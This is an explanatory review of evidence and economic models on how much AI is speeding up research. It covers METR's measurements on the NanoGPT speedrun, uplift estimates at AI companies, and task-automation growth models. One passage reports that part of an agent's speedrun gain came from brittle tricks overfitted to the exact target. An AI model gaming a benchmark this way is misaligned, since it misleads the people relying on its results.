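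The finding about topics bears more directly on where freed time goes. Hao and colleagues mapped papers so that similar ones were close together, and found that AI research covered about 5% less ground than other research. Papers that cited the same AI work also engaged with one another 22% less. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users cite a more diverse set of earlier work. The two findings are compatible, because a scientist can read more widely while choosing the same popular problem as others.

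Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards areas with plenty of data, where it works best. The narrowing in what scientists study is small, and much of it predates today's models. But if they are right, the tasks AI does badly may be getting less human attention in fields where data are scarce.

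## From faster tasks to faster progress in AI research

AI research is the best-measured field. Its records begin with the hours agents work, but the important question is how much sooner better models arrive. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values OpenAI researchers' use of agents at list prices. If that use doubled every month, it would grow 64-fold in six months. No estimate of how much faster AI models are improving is close to that.

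### From agent hours to freed time

Suppose a company's 100 researchers work a total of 800 hours a day. Each day their agents attempt work that would take people 1,000 hours, and half of it is usable. The researchers would have done only 300 hours of that usable work without agents. The other 200 hours' worth is extra charts and small tools that nobody would have made by hand. Instructing and checking the agents takes 100 hours, so the company saves 200 hours a day, and its staff can do what used to be a day's work in 600 hours instead of 800. If they use the freed time as productively as the rest, their uplift is 1.33.

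These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's records contain all these losses except the extra charts, which come from surveys of other workers. The calculation doesn't include the agents' running time, because the uplift depends on what they finished and how much effort it took people to use it.

### The budget at which people become better value

Agents also cost money, both for the models and for the experiments they run. METR's July 2026 note proposes a measure that includes both costs, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones.

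METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR had earlier counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The contest's training runs are tiny compared with those of leading models, but some of its ideas have spread. Muon, a training method invented for the contest, was used to train the much larger Kimi K2.

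To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors. They estimated that six of their records, which together gave a 9.8% improvement, had taken about 142 hours. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for other records and arrived at about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

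It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and retested their reported improvements. Those from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only random variation in the timings, so both models had horizons of zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final gain of about 1.5%. At METR's price, $10,000 of human work would have bought a gain of about 4%.

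The horizon is sensitive to what a 1% gain costs people, which is very uncertain. At $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. METR also thinks its set-up was wasteful, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain, and some of the rest came from brittle tricks overfitted to the exact target. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the dollar figures are already out of date.

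A laboratory should usually switch from an agent to people before the agent reaches its horizon. Suppose a person charges $2,500 for each 1% gain, while an agent gains 1% with its first $500 and another 0.3% with the next $2,750. The agent's horizon is $3,250, because a person would also charge that much for 1.3%. But a person would have gained 1.1% with the last $2,750, so the agent is worth using only for the first $500, which saves $2,000.

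### Why a second run does not double the gain

An agent that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 won't produce twice the gain if a laboratory runs it twice. METR explains this with what it calls an apple-picking model, in which agents can find only some kinds of improvement. Suppose a tree has 1,000 apples and an agent can reach only the lowest 100. The first run picks 80 of them. A second run that is just as thorough picks 80% of the remaining 20, so the total is 96 apples instead of 160. A person with a ladder picks more slowly but can keep going for much longer.

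In the model, earlier work by people does not affect how agents compare with people, but earlier work by agents does, because it removes improvements that the next agent could have found. METR's starting record already contained some AI contributions, so the test may have slightly understated what the agents could do. The model also implies that a laboratory gains more from a new agent with a longer reach than from extra copies of the old one.

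The agents' work in the contest mostly fits the idea that they find only easy improvements. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely by changing a few settings, and the maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". But GPT-5.5 also rebuilt the way the program loads its data, which was the change the maintainer liked best. An AI system called Station had earlier found that the program was ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR found that the four records credited partly to AI by April 2026 were not much shallower than a random selection of recent human ones. Four records are too few to settle whether agents are limited to easy improvements.

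The expenditure horizon also covers only agents working alone. Most AI researchers now work with an agent, and the two together might do better than either alone, but METR has not measured the curve for that combination.

### From uplift to effective researchers

People duplicate each other's work too. Two teams may try the same idea in the same week, or one may spend a month on something that another has just made pointless. Economists usually allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1:

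research output ∝ (number of researchers)^λ

A common choice is λ = 0.75, although nobody has measured it precisely. At that value, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 1.68, and having ten times as many researchers multiplies it by 5.6. At λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers would multiply output by only 3.2.

This parallel-work penalty applies to extra workers more than to faster ones. If AI makes each of 100 researchers twice as fast, they still pursue the same number of projects at once, and output doubles. At λ = 0.75, matching that output would take about 252 unaided researchers, so the laboratory has about 252 effective researchers. If AI instead acts as a second team of 100, the laboratory has 200 effective researchers and output rises by only 68%. Many copies of one model may raise output by even less, since they are likely to have the same ideas.

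Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If thinking and experiments matter equally and the supply of experiments stays fixed, quadrupling the thinking doubles output at an elasticity of substitution of 1 and multiplies it by 1.6 at 0.5. Limited computing power hardly mattered in the speedrun, where both contributors had spent only $3,000–4,000 on chips and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". It matters a great deal at the companies, because researchers can confirm some ideas only in a training run that costs millions of dollars.

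Finally, better research is only part of why new models improve. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) measures progress in effective compute, which is how much more computing power the old algorithms would have needed to match a new model. This measure includes gains from both larger training runs and better algorithms. If half of past progress came from larger runs, and these keep growing at the old rate, speeding up algorithmic progress by 14% speeds up overall progress by only 7%. The results below apply this to the invented company of 100 researchers, with an elasticity of 0.5 between thinking and experiments.

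| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Work that agents attempt each day, in human hours | 1,000 |
| Usable work | 500 |
| Work that people would otherwise have done | 300 |
| Human time saved, after instructing and checking | 200 |
| Uplift | 1.33 |
| Effective researchers | 147 |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | 1.14 |
| Pace of overall progress | 1.07 |

The number of effective researchers rises by almost half while progress speeds up by 7%, so either figure quoted alone could mislead readers about how much the company has changed.

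### What staff report and what companies estimate

Self-reported uplift is much higher than 1.33. METR's July note cites a figure of around fourfold from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks). The note also cites a figure of around twofold from METR's own survey of technical workers. Both sources recommend great caution.

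Anthropic's estimates of its overall acceleration are lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the company's August 2026 report said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites the later system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which gave a factor of at least 1.5. METR's survey has no comparable figure because its respondents, who included academics and many others, do not share one rate of progress.

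A fourfold uplift is compatible with a pace of progress just below double. If the supply of experiments is fixed, even a real fourfold uplift would raise research output only 1.6 to 2 times.

The fourfold figure may also be wrong. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the small sample and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and noted that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. The Mythos Preview card also relies on a small sample for at least one question. Only 18 people said whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it, and four thought it could.

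### Code, experiments and capability scores

Output measures don't depend on anyone's impressions. OpenAI's November 2026 report tracks three, listed here roughly from the easiest to count to the most relevant: lines of code changed, research experiments, and a capability score called OpenAI ECI. Code can grow without any new ideas, as it did at Anthropic, where daily merged code rose eightfold. Experiments are closer to research, but counting them gives a hundred variations on a poor idea more weight than one decisive test.

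Growing computing power makes all three harder to interpret. For example, OpenAI reported a record number of experiments per experimenter for August, but this may be partly due to extra chips. If a company's experiments also get bigger, the count could stay flat even as research speeds up. A useful comparison would hold both computing power and experiment size constant.

The usual public measure of AI capabilities is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra's 169. Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate, and Claude Fable 5.2 came roughly two months after GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra's own score had moved three points since its release, from 166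 to 169, which is more than half of that gap, so a single jump is weak evidence of a faster trend.

A higher score could also come from a larger training run, though there is reason to think this matters less than outsiders assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of that number have typically been too high.

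Computing power is still part of the explanation. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. A company that buys more chips may therefore make faster algorithmic progress even if its researchers never use an agent.

Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a month after OpenAI released its own. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text before the later stages of training. It can still track progress after models can answer a benchmark's hardest questions, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage where models learn much of what makes them useful for science and code. If AI were speeding up mainly that stage, the loss curve would not show it.

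### How much faster one company is moving

The most thorough attempt to measure the last conversion is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

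The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which could mean that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

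METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress, so outsiders cannot check this. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. AI is easiest to train and test on such tasks.

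The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone speeds up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times the historical pace (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Rough arithmetic gives a similar answer. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, the pace with AI alone is 1.8 times the historical one, assuming the causes add up, or 1.74 times (2^0.8) if they multiply.

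Lifland and colleagues stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. The next table shows the uplift that a factor of 1.7 would require, assuming that training runs and the supply of experiments grow no faster than before and that thinking and experiments matter equally.

| Share of past progress from algorithms | Algorithmic speed-up needed | Uplift needed if σ = 1 | Uplift needed if σ = 0.5 |
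|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 5.8 | Impossible |
| 75% | 1.9 | 3.7 | 29 |
| 100% | 1.7 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

The top right-hand cell is impossible because unlimited thinking could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress. If Kaplan is right that algorithms dominate, the lower rows apply, and a fourfold uplift would be enough at σ = 1 but not at σ = 0.5. So either AI thinking makes up for scarce experiments better than σ = 0.5 allows, or researchers' uplift by October was well above fourfold, or 1.7 is too high.

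The speed-up of 1.7 also surprised the people who calculated it. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had extrapolated software engineers' uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means no help. Going from 1.5 to 2 on this measure counts as a doubling.

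For the new forecast, they kept only the model runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for an AI system that a company would rather have than all its human researchers was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which pointed to late 2027 or mid-2028. They now expect such a system in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

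Filtering a model this way assumes that the measurement is correct. When a model gives an observation a chance of less than 4%, the model or the observation may be wrong. This observation depends on METR's tentative 80% figure and on a benchmark trend with a wide range. If the true acceleration is 1.4, as METR found across all developers, and AI causes 80% of it, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so this would be at the top of his range.

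Some other explanations involve no help from AI. Before METR's assessment, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic may have caught up after lagging on the index, or done one unusually large training run that it couldn't repeat. Todd inferred from Mythos's price that the model was about five times as large as its predecessor. Kaplan's remark that outsiders overestimate training compute casts doubt on such inferences, though a larger model could still explain part of a single jump.

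Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged. The scores of unreleased models make that reading hard to defend, and adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Todd seems to have changed position too, and in November extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures to nearly full automation by the end of 2027.

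More benchmark scores may not resolve the disagreement. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and METR's next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds in its full title that they "are getting harder to measure". Capability scores also lag behind the research, because an idea from May might not reach a finished model until autumn. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomised experiments inside AI companies, which would be a more direct test if they compared the improvements that still help in a full-scale training run.

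## Why large gains may wait for the last human tasks

The gain from automating a research task depends on how many other tasks still need people. Automating the last tenth of the work can raise output far more than automating the first tenth. Anyone who extends a recent trend in AI research overlooks this, because they assume that future automation will raise output about as much as past automation did.

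### Twenty years of steady automation

Suppose a research project used to take 100 days of human work, and each year AI takes over another five days' worth of that work. People move to the remaining tasks, and AI always produces 1,000 times the original output on the tasks it does. Benjamin Jones's formula then gives these outputs, as multiples of the original.

| Year | Original work still done by people | Output if σ = 0 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.8 |
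|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 50% | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 15 | 25% | 4 | 16 | 108 |
| 18 | 10% | 10 | 92 | 457 |
| 19 | 5% | 20 | 290 | 727 |
| 20 | None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At σ = 0, output doubles in the first ten years, growing about 7% a year. It reaches 20 in year 19 and then rises 50-fold in year 20, whereas growth at 7% a year would have brought it only to about 4 by then. AI takes over five days of work in year 20, as in each earlier year, but these are the last five, so people no longer limit output. At σ = 0.8, most of the gain comes earlier, and the final step adds only 38%.

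The jump also requires plenty of AI. If AI produced only ten times the original output on each task, output at σ = 0 would reach about 10 in year 18 and stay there.

The timing of the gains also depends on the pace of automation. If AI took over a tenth of the remaining human work each year, instead of a fixed five days, people would still be doing 12% of the original work after 20 years. At σ = 0, output would grow by a steady 11% a year, without a jump.

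### When the last sub-task goes

In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec (2021) examines how the last step of automation affects the people involved. Each task in the model has two complementary sub-tasks, and machines and people are substitutes within a sub-task. Automation is partial when only people can do the second sub-task and full when machines can do both.

The next table shows a simple case in which the sub-tasks are equally important, σ between them is 0.5, and a machine can perfectly replace a person in any sub-task it can do. Everyone earns what a little more of their work would add to output.

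| Machine work per unit of human work | Output, partial automation | Human share of income | Output, full automation | Human share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 9 | 3.6 | 90% | 10 | 10% |
| 99 | 3.96 | 99% | 100 | 1% |

Under partial automation, going from 9 to 99 units of machine work raises output by only 10%, and nearly all the income goes to people because their sub-task is the scarce one. Under full automation, the same increase raises output tenfold, while people's total income stays the same and their share shrinks to 1%. People and machines are now substitutes rather than complements, and adding machines lowers the human share of income instead of raising it.

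One essential task that machines can never do is enough to prevent this switch. If the number of people and their productivity also stay the same, growth eventually stops.

The model implies that people and machines become harder to substitute for each other during partial automation and easier later on. Growiec cites one study in which the US elasticity of substitution has fallen since the 1980s and two in which it has been rising, so it is not yet clear from the data which phase the economy is in.

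### The US economy as a set of tasks

*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole US economy. In its model, firms produce goods by combining many tasks with σ below 1, and they give each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. Some output pays for research, which adds to a stock of ideas. New ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly, so machines take over more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more research.

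Switching a task from a person to a machine adds nothing to output at first, because firms switch when both cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving much faster than the person would have.

In this model, research involves the same tasks as the rest of the economy, with the same mix of people and machines, so AI can't automate science any sooner than it automates everything else. The simulations are therefore a poor forecast for AI research or mathematics, but they still show how slowly a growing supply of ideas can take effect when many tasks need people.

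To work out how much automation contributed in the past, Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks take at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks people keep. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing but not at arithmetic. In research, the assumption fits calculation, which once took up a lot of time and was automated early. It fits laboratory work and the care of trial patients less well, since both take many hours and still need people.

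Nobody has historical records of which tasks machines did, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, they took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, the US would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

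ChatGPT's estimates of the automation rate are the weakest part of this analysis. If the true rate were half as high as estimated, the minimum gap would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

### The simulated future

Jones and Tonetti simulate two speeds of progress. In the slow case, machines improve as they have across US business since 1950. In the fast case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. For each speed, they consider three outcomes: people keep 3% of tasks forever, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do everything.

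In the March 2026 version of the slow case, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The three endings look the same for 75 years. Then growth explodes if machines can do every task. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work.

In the model's fast case, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks stay human. Infinite income is impossible, and it appears in the model partly because the model leaves out land and natural resources.

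Jones and Tonetti's estimates changed as they revised the model. In the slow case, the gain by 2060 was 19% in their January version and 15% in a May talk by Chad Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The fast case became faster, with growth of 13% by 2040. In February, they had summarised their results as explosive growth with a 75-year delay, according to Balsinde (2026) in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of their Princeton talk.

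If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, a simple ratio determines whether growth explodes:

Φ ≈ (g + x/(1 − σ)) / G

Here g is the yearly improvement in people's productivity at a task, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and G is the economy's growth rate. Growth explodes if Φ (phi) is above 1. With g = 0.5%, x = 1.7%, σ = 0.3 and G = 3%, Φ is about 1. With the computer industry's x of about 4%, it is about 2. An x of 1.75% would cross the threshold, and ChatGPT's estimates are far too imprecise to rule that out. But growth accelerates so slowly near the threshold that crossing it would make little difference for decades.

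The results also depend on a low σ. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports that in the model, a tenfold productivity gain in tasks worth 1% of GDP raises output by less than 1%, while a tenfold loss in the same tasks immediately cuts output by 68%. The formula gives the 68% loss at σ = 0.2, but at 0.5, the value Benjamin Jones uses for research, the loss would be 8%.

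Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an illustration by Chad Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives this result at the same low value, σ = 0.2, if the replaced workers do nothing else. If they could all do the other half of the work equally well, output would be 2.4 times as high as before. Many office workers can't quickly become electricians, so the actual gain is probably between the two.

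Chad Jones has also worked on a model with much faster growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, simulates three speeds of automation up to 2030. In the slowest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the fastest, it does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP grows by 15% a year. The speeds are assumptions, so the results are not forecasts. According to the Chinese site Huxiu, Jones has been an employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford.

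Other economists doubt that growth will be so fast. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, even though they think AI's capabilities are already exploding.

### A second average, across industries

Even a huge speed-up in some research fields may not last across the whole economy because of the averaging across industries, which is the second half of Benjamin Jones's double bottleneck.

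Suppose AI speeds up research so much in half of the economy that productivity there grows by 20% a year, while the other half continues at 2%. If the elasticity of substitution between the halves (σ) is 0.5 and nobody changes jobs, the economy grows by 10% in the first year but only 2.7% in the twentieth. The fast half is still improving by 20% a year, but its products have become so plentiful that producing more of them adds little. If people moved freely to the slow half, growth in the twentieth year would be 4.9%.

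This second average matters a lot to anyone who hopes to see the effects of faster research in the GDP figures, though it doesn't matter to someone who wants a particular result, such as a cure for a disease.

### Whether the model automates too slowly

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model's structure but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Chad Jones's fastest scenario. It predicts general-purpose robots by around the end of this decade and, by about 2030, AI that is more productive than people at every task needed for growth. It also notes that the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI.

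Jones and Tonetti's task counts show how large a break this would be. In 2023, people did 19% of the tasks. At the historical rate of automation, they would do 14% in 2040, and at the computer industry's rate, about 10%. For their share to fall to 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year, 20 times the historical rate. That is conceivable for work on a computer, since OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months. It is much harder to believe for rewiring old buildings, because someone has to manufacture and maintain the robots.

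Bayesian Investor expects some bottlenecks, such as energy, to remain after 2030, but argues that most of them will not involve human labour. If so, growth could be far faster than in the model but still limited.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that an idea in the model improves productivity across all tasks, whereas firms would probably direct their research at bottlenecks, where a solution is most valuable. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) has a version of this in which machines improve at a task by gathering data on it. When tasks are complements, investment favours those with little data, and machines can eventually take over all tasks.

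This objection is only partly convincing. Firms have always had reasons to remove bottlenecks, and the historical automation rate already includes the results of their efforts. The model therefore leaves out only an increase in those efforts or in how well they work.

Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the population. They would help with any task they can do, but adding more of them won't relieve a bottleneck in a task that none of them can do.

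More seriously, the model leaves out the help AI can give people with their own tasks. For example, a scientist deciding which experiment to run can ask AI to list the alternatives and criticise the plan. If new ideas raised people's productivity twice as fast as Jones and Tonetti assume, Φ in the slow case would rise from 0.95 to about 1.1, past the threshold for explosive growth. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building models that include them.

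### Redesigning the work

A team can also change its methods so that it needs less of the scarce task. Suppose everything in a project is instant except for ten days of human judgement. If the team replaces half that judgement with a huge automated search, the project takes five days instead of ten, even though AI has not become any better at judgement.

Mathematics has already moved in this direction. OpenAI's model tried thousands of problems, so nobody had to predict which ones it could solve. It failed at most of them, but the approach was practical because each attempt took few resources and Lean could check many of the results.

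Drug developers would like to replace slow experiments with simulations in the same way. But a simulated trial is useful only if it predicts what happens in patients. If it predicts no better than animal tests, companies will send more bad drugs into phase II, where most will fail.

Growiec's examples of full automation also illustrate redesign. Kodak employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, while Instagram was founded by a team of fifteen. The bookseller Borders computerised its inventory and invoices, whereas Amazon sold books without shops. Growiec says that Amazon provides the whole service "without any human input", but its warehouses still rely on human workers. Both newcomers succeeded through a different process rather than by automating their rivals' last manual step. Digital photography had made film unnecessary, and online ordering did the same for bookshops.

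In Jones and Tonetti's model every task is essential, so work can be redesigned to do a task in a new way but not to drop it. The model therefore understates the gains from redesign. But people have been redesigning work for as long as they have had machines, and US income per person has still grown by only about 2% a year for 150 years. Redesign would suddenly accelerate growth only if AI made it much easier to redesign work than it has been.

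### AI that automates the remaining tasks

AI research can produce systems that automate more of AI research. Jones and Tonetti include a loop of this kind for the whole economy, but Coey points out that they don't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. In their model, better AI therefore can't speed up AI research in particular.

A small change to the 100-day project shows what this loop could do. Suppose AI again takes over five days of work in the first year, but the pace of automation then rises in proportion to research output. At σ = 0, output is 1 divided by the share of work that people still do, h, and solving for h gives

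h² = 1 − t/10

where t is the time in years. People still do half the work after seven and a half years, and output has only doubled. Machines take over the other half in the next two and a half years. The whole process takes ten years instead of 20, and most of the acceleration comes right at the end.

The formula assumes that the last days of work are no harder to automate than the first. If each day took more research to automate than the one before, the loop could be much weaker. A faster research team also can't shorten a clinical trial or speed up a legally required human approval. The loop is therefore most plausible for research that consists mainly of thinking and computing.

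*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. That seems logically right, but it does not resolve the disagreement about speed.

### New work for people

New technology displaces people from some tasks, but it also creates new tasks that machines cannot yet do, and people find work again in these. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, as Growiec summarises them, call this the reinstatement effect. It can delay or prevent the end of human work.

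Suppose a project starts with 100 days of human work. Each year AI takes over a tenth of what remains, while new tools create two days of new human work. The total falls towards 20 days but never below, because at 20 days AI removes two days of work a year, the same amount the tools add. By Amdahl's law, the project can never go more than five times as fast as it originally did.

This may be roughly what happened in particle physics, Bronwyn Hall's example of a computerised field that still needs people. Physicists had to design detectors and interpret more data than anyone could have handled before. The research also became more ambitious, so comparing its speed with that of earlier experiments would understate the benefit of computers.

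Growiec replies to Acemoglu and Restrepo that new tasks bring work back to people only if machines can't do them as soon as they appear. For example, scientists now spend time checking AI output, which they didn't need to do before. In mathematics, however, AI has helped to automate this new task within a few years, and proof assistants already do much of the checking.

### How quickly the last tasks could fall

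How abrupt the rise is depends on σ, the AI supply per task, whether automation speeds itself up, and how much new human work appears. It also depends on how many tasks are far harder than the rest and how quickly AI learns to do them. Tadepalli estimates these last two for AI research, using task length as a measure of difficulty.

An AI's time horizon is usually defined as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Tadepalli assumes the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months, the faster pace seen since 2023. A number called the tail index then determines how much human work is left. If the index is low, many tasks are very long, and the same increase in the horizon removes fewer of them.

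| Tail index | Share of human tasks still left after the horizon doubles | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 (lowest) | 70% | 37% |
| 1.31 (main estimate) | 40% | 8% |
| 1.87 (highest) | 27% | 3% |

In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, over 98% of the human tasks would remain after a year. The gap between this and Tadepalli's result is partly reasonable, because Tadepalli looks at AI research and not the whole economy. The data also contribute to it, because the horizon and the tail index both rely on one set of test tasks, which are easier to specify and grade than most research.

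The pace may not last either. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the horizon would double only about every nine months.

With this kind of distribution, the share of human tasks never reaches zero, so no single step produces a 50-fold jump. Output would rise quickly but fairly smoothly until AI labour or computing power became scarce. A sudden jump requires a small group of tasks that AI cannot do for years and that are then automated together. Tests based on task length could easily miss such a group, because some of the tasks that are hardest to automate are short. For example, an experienced scientist may need only ten minutes to see that a project is not worth continuing.
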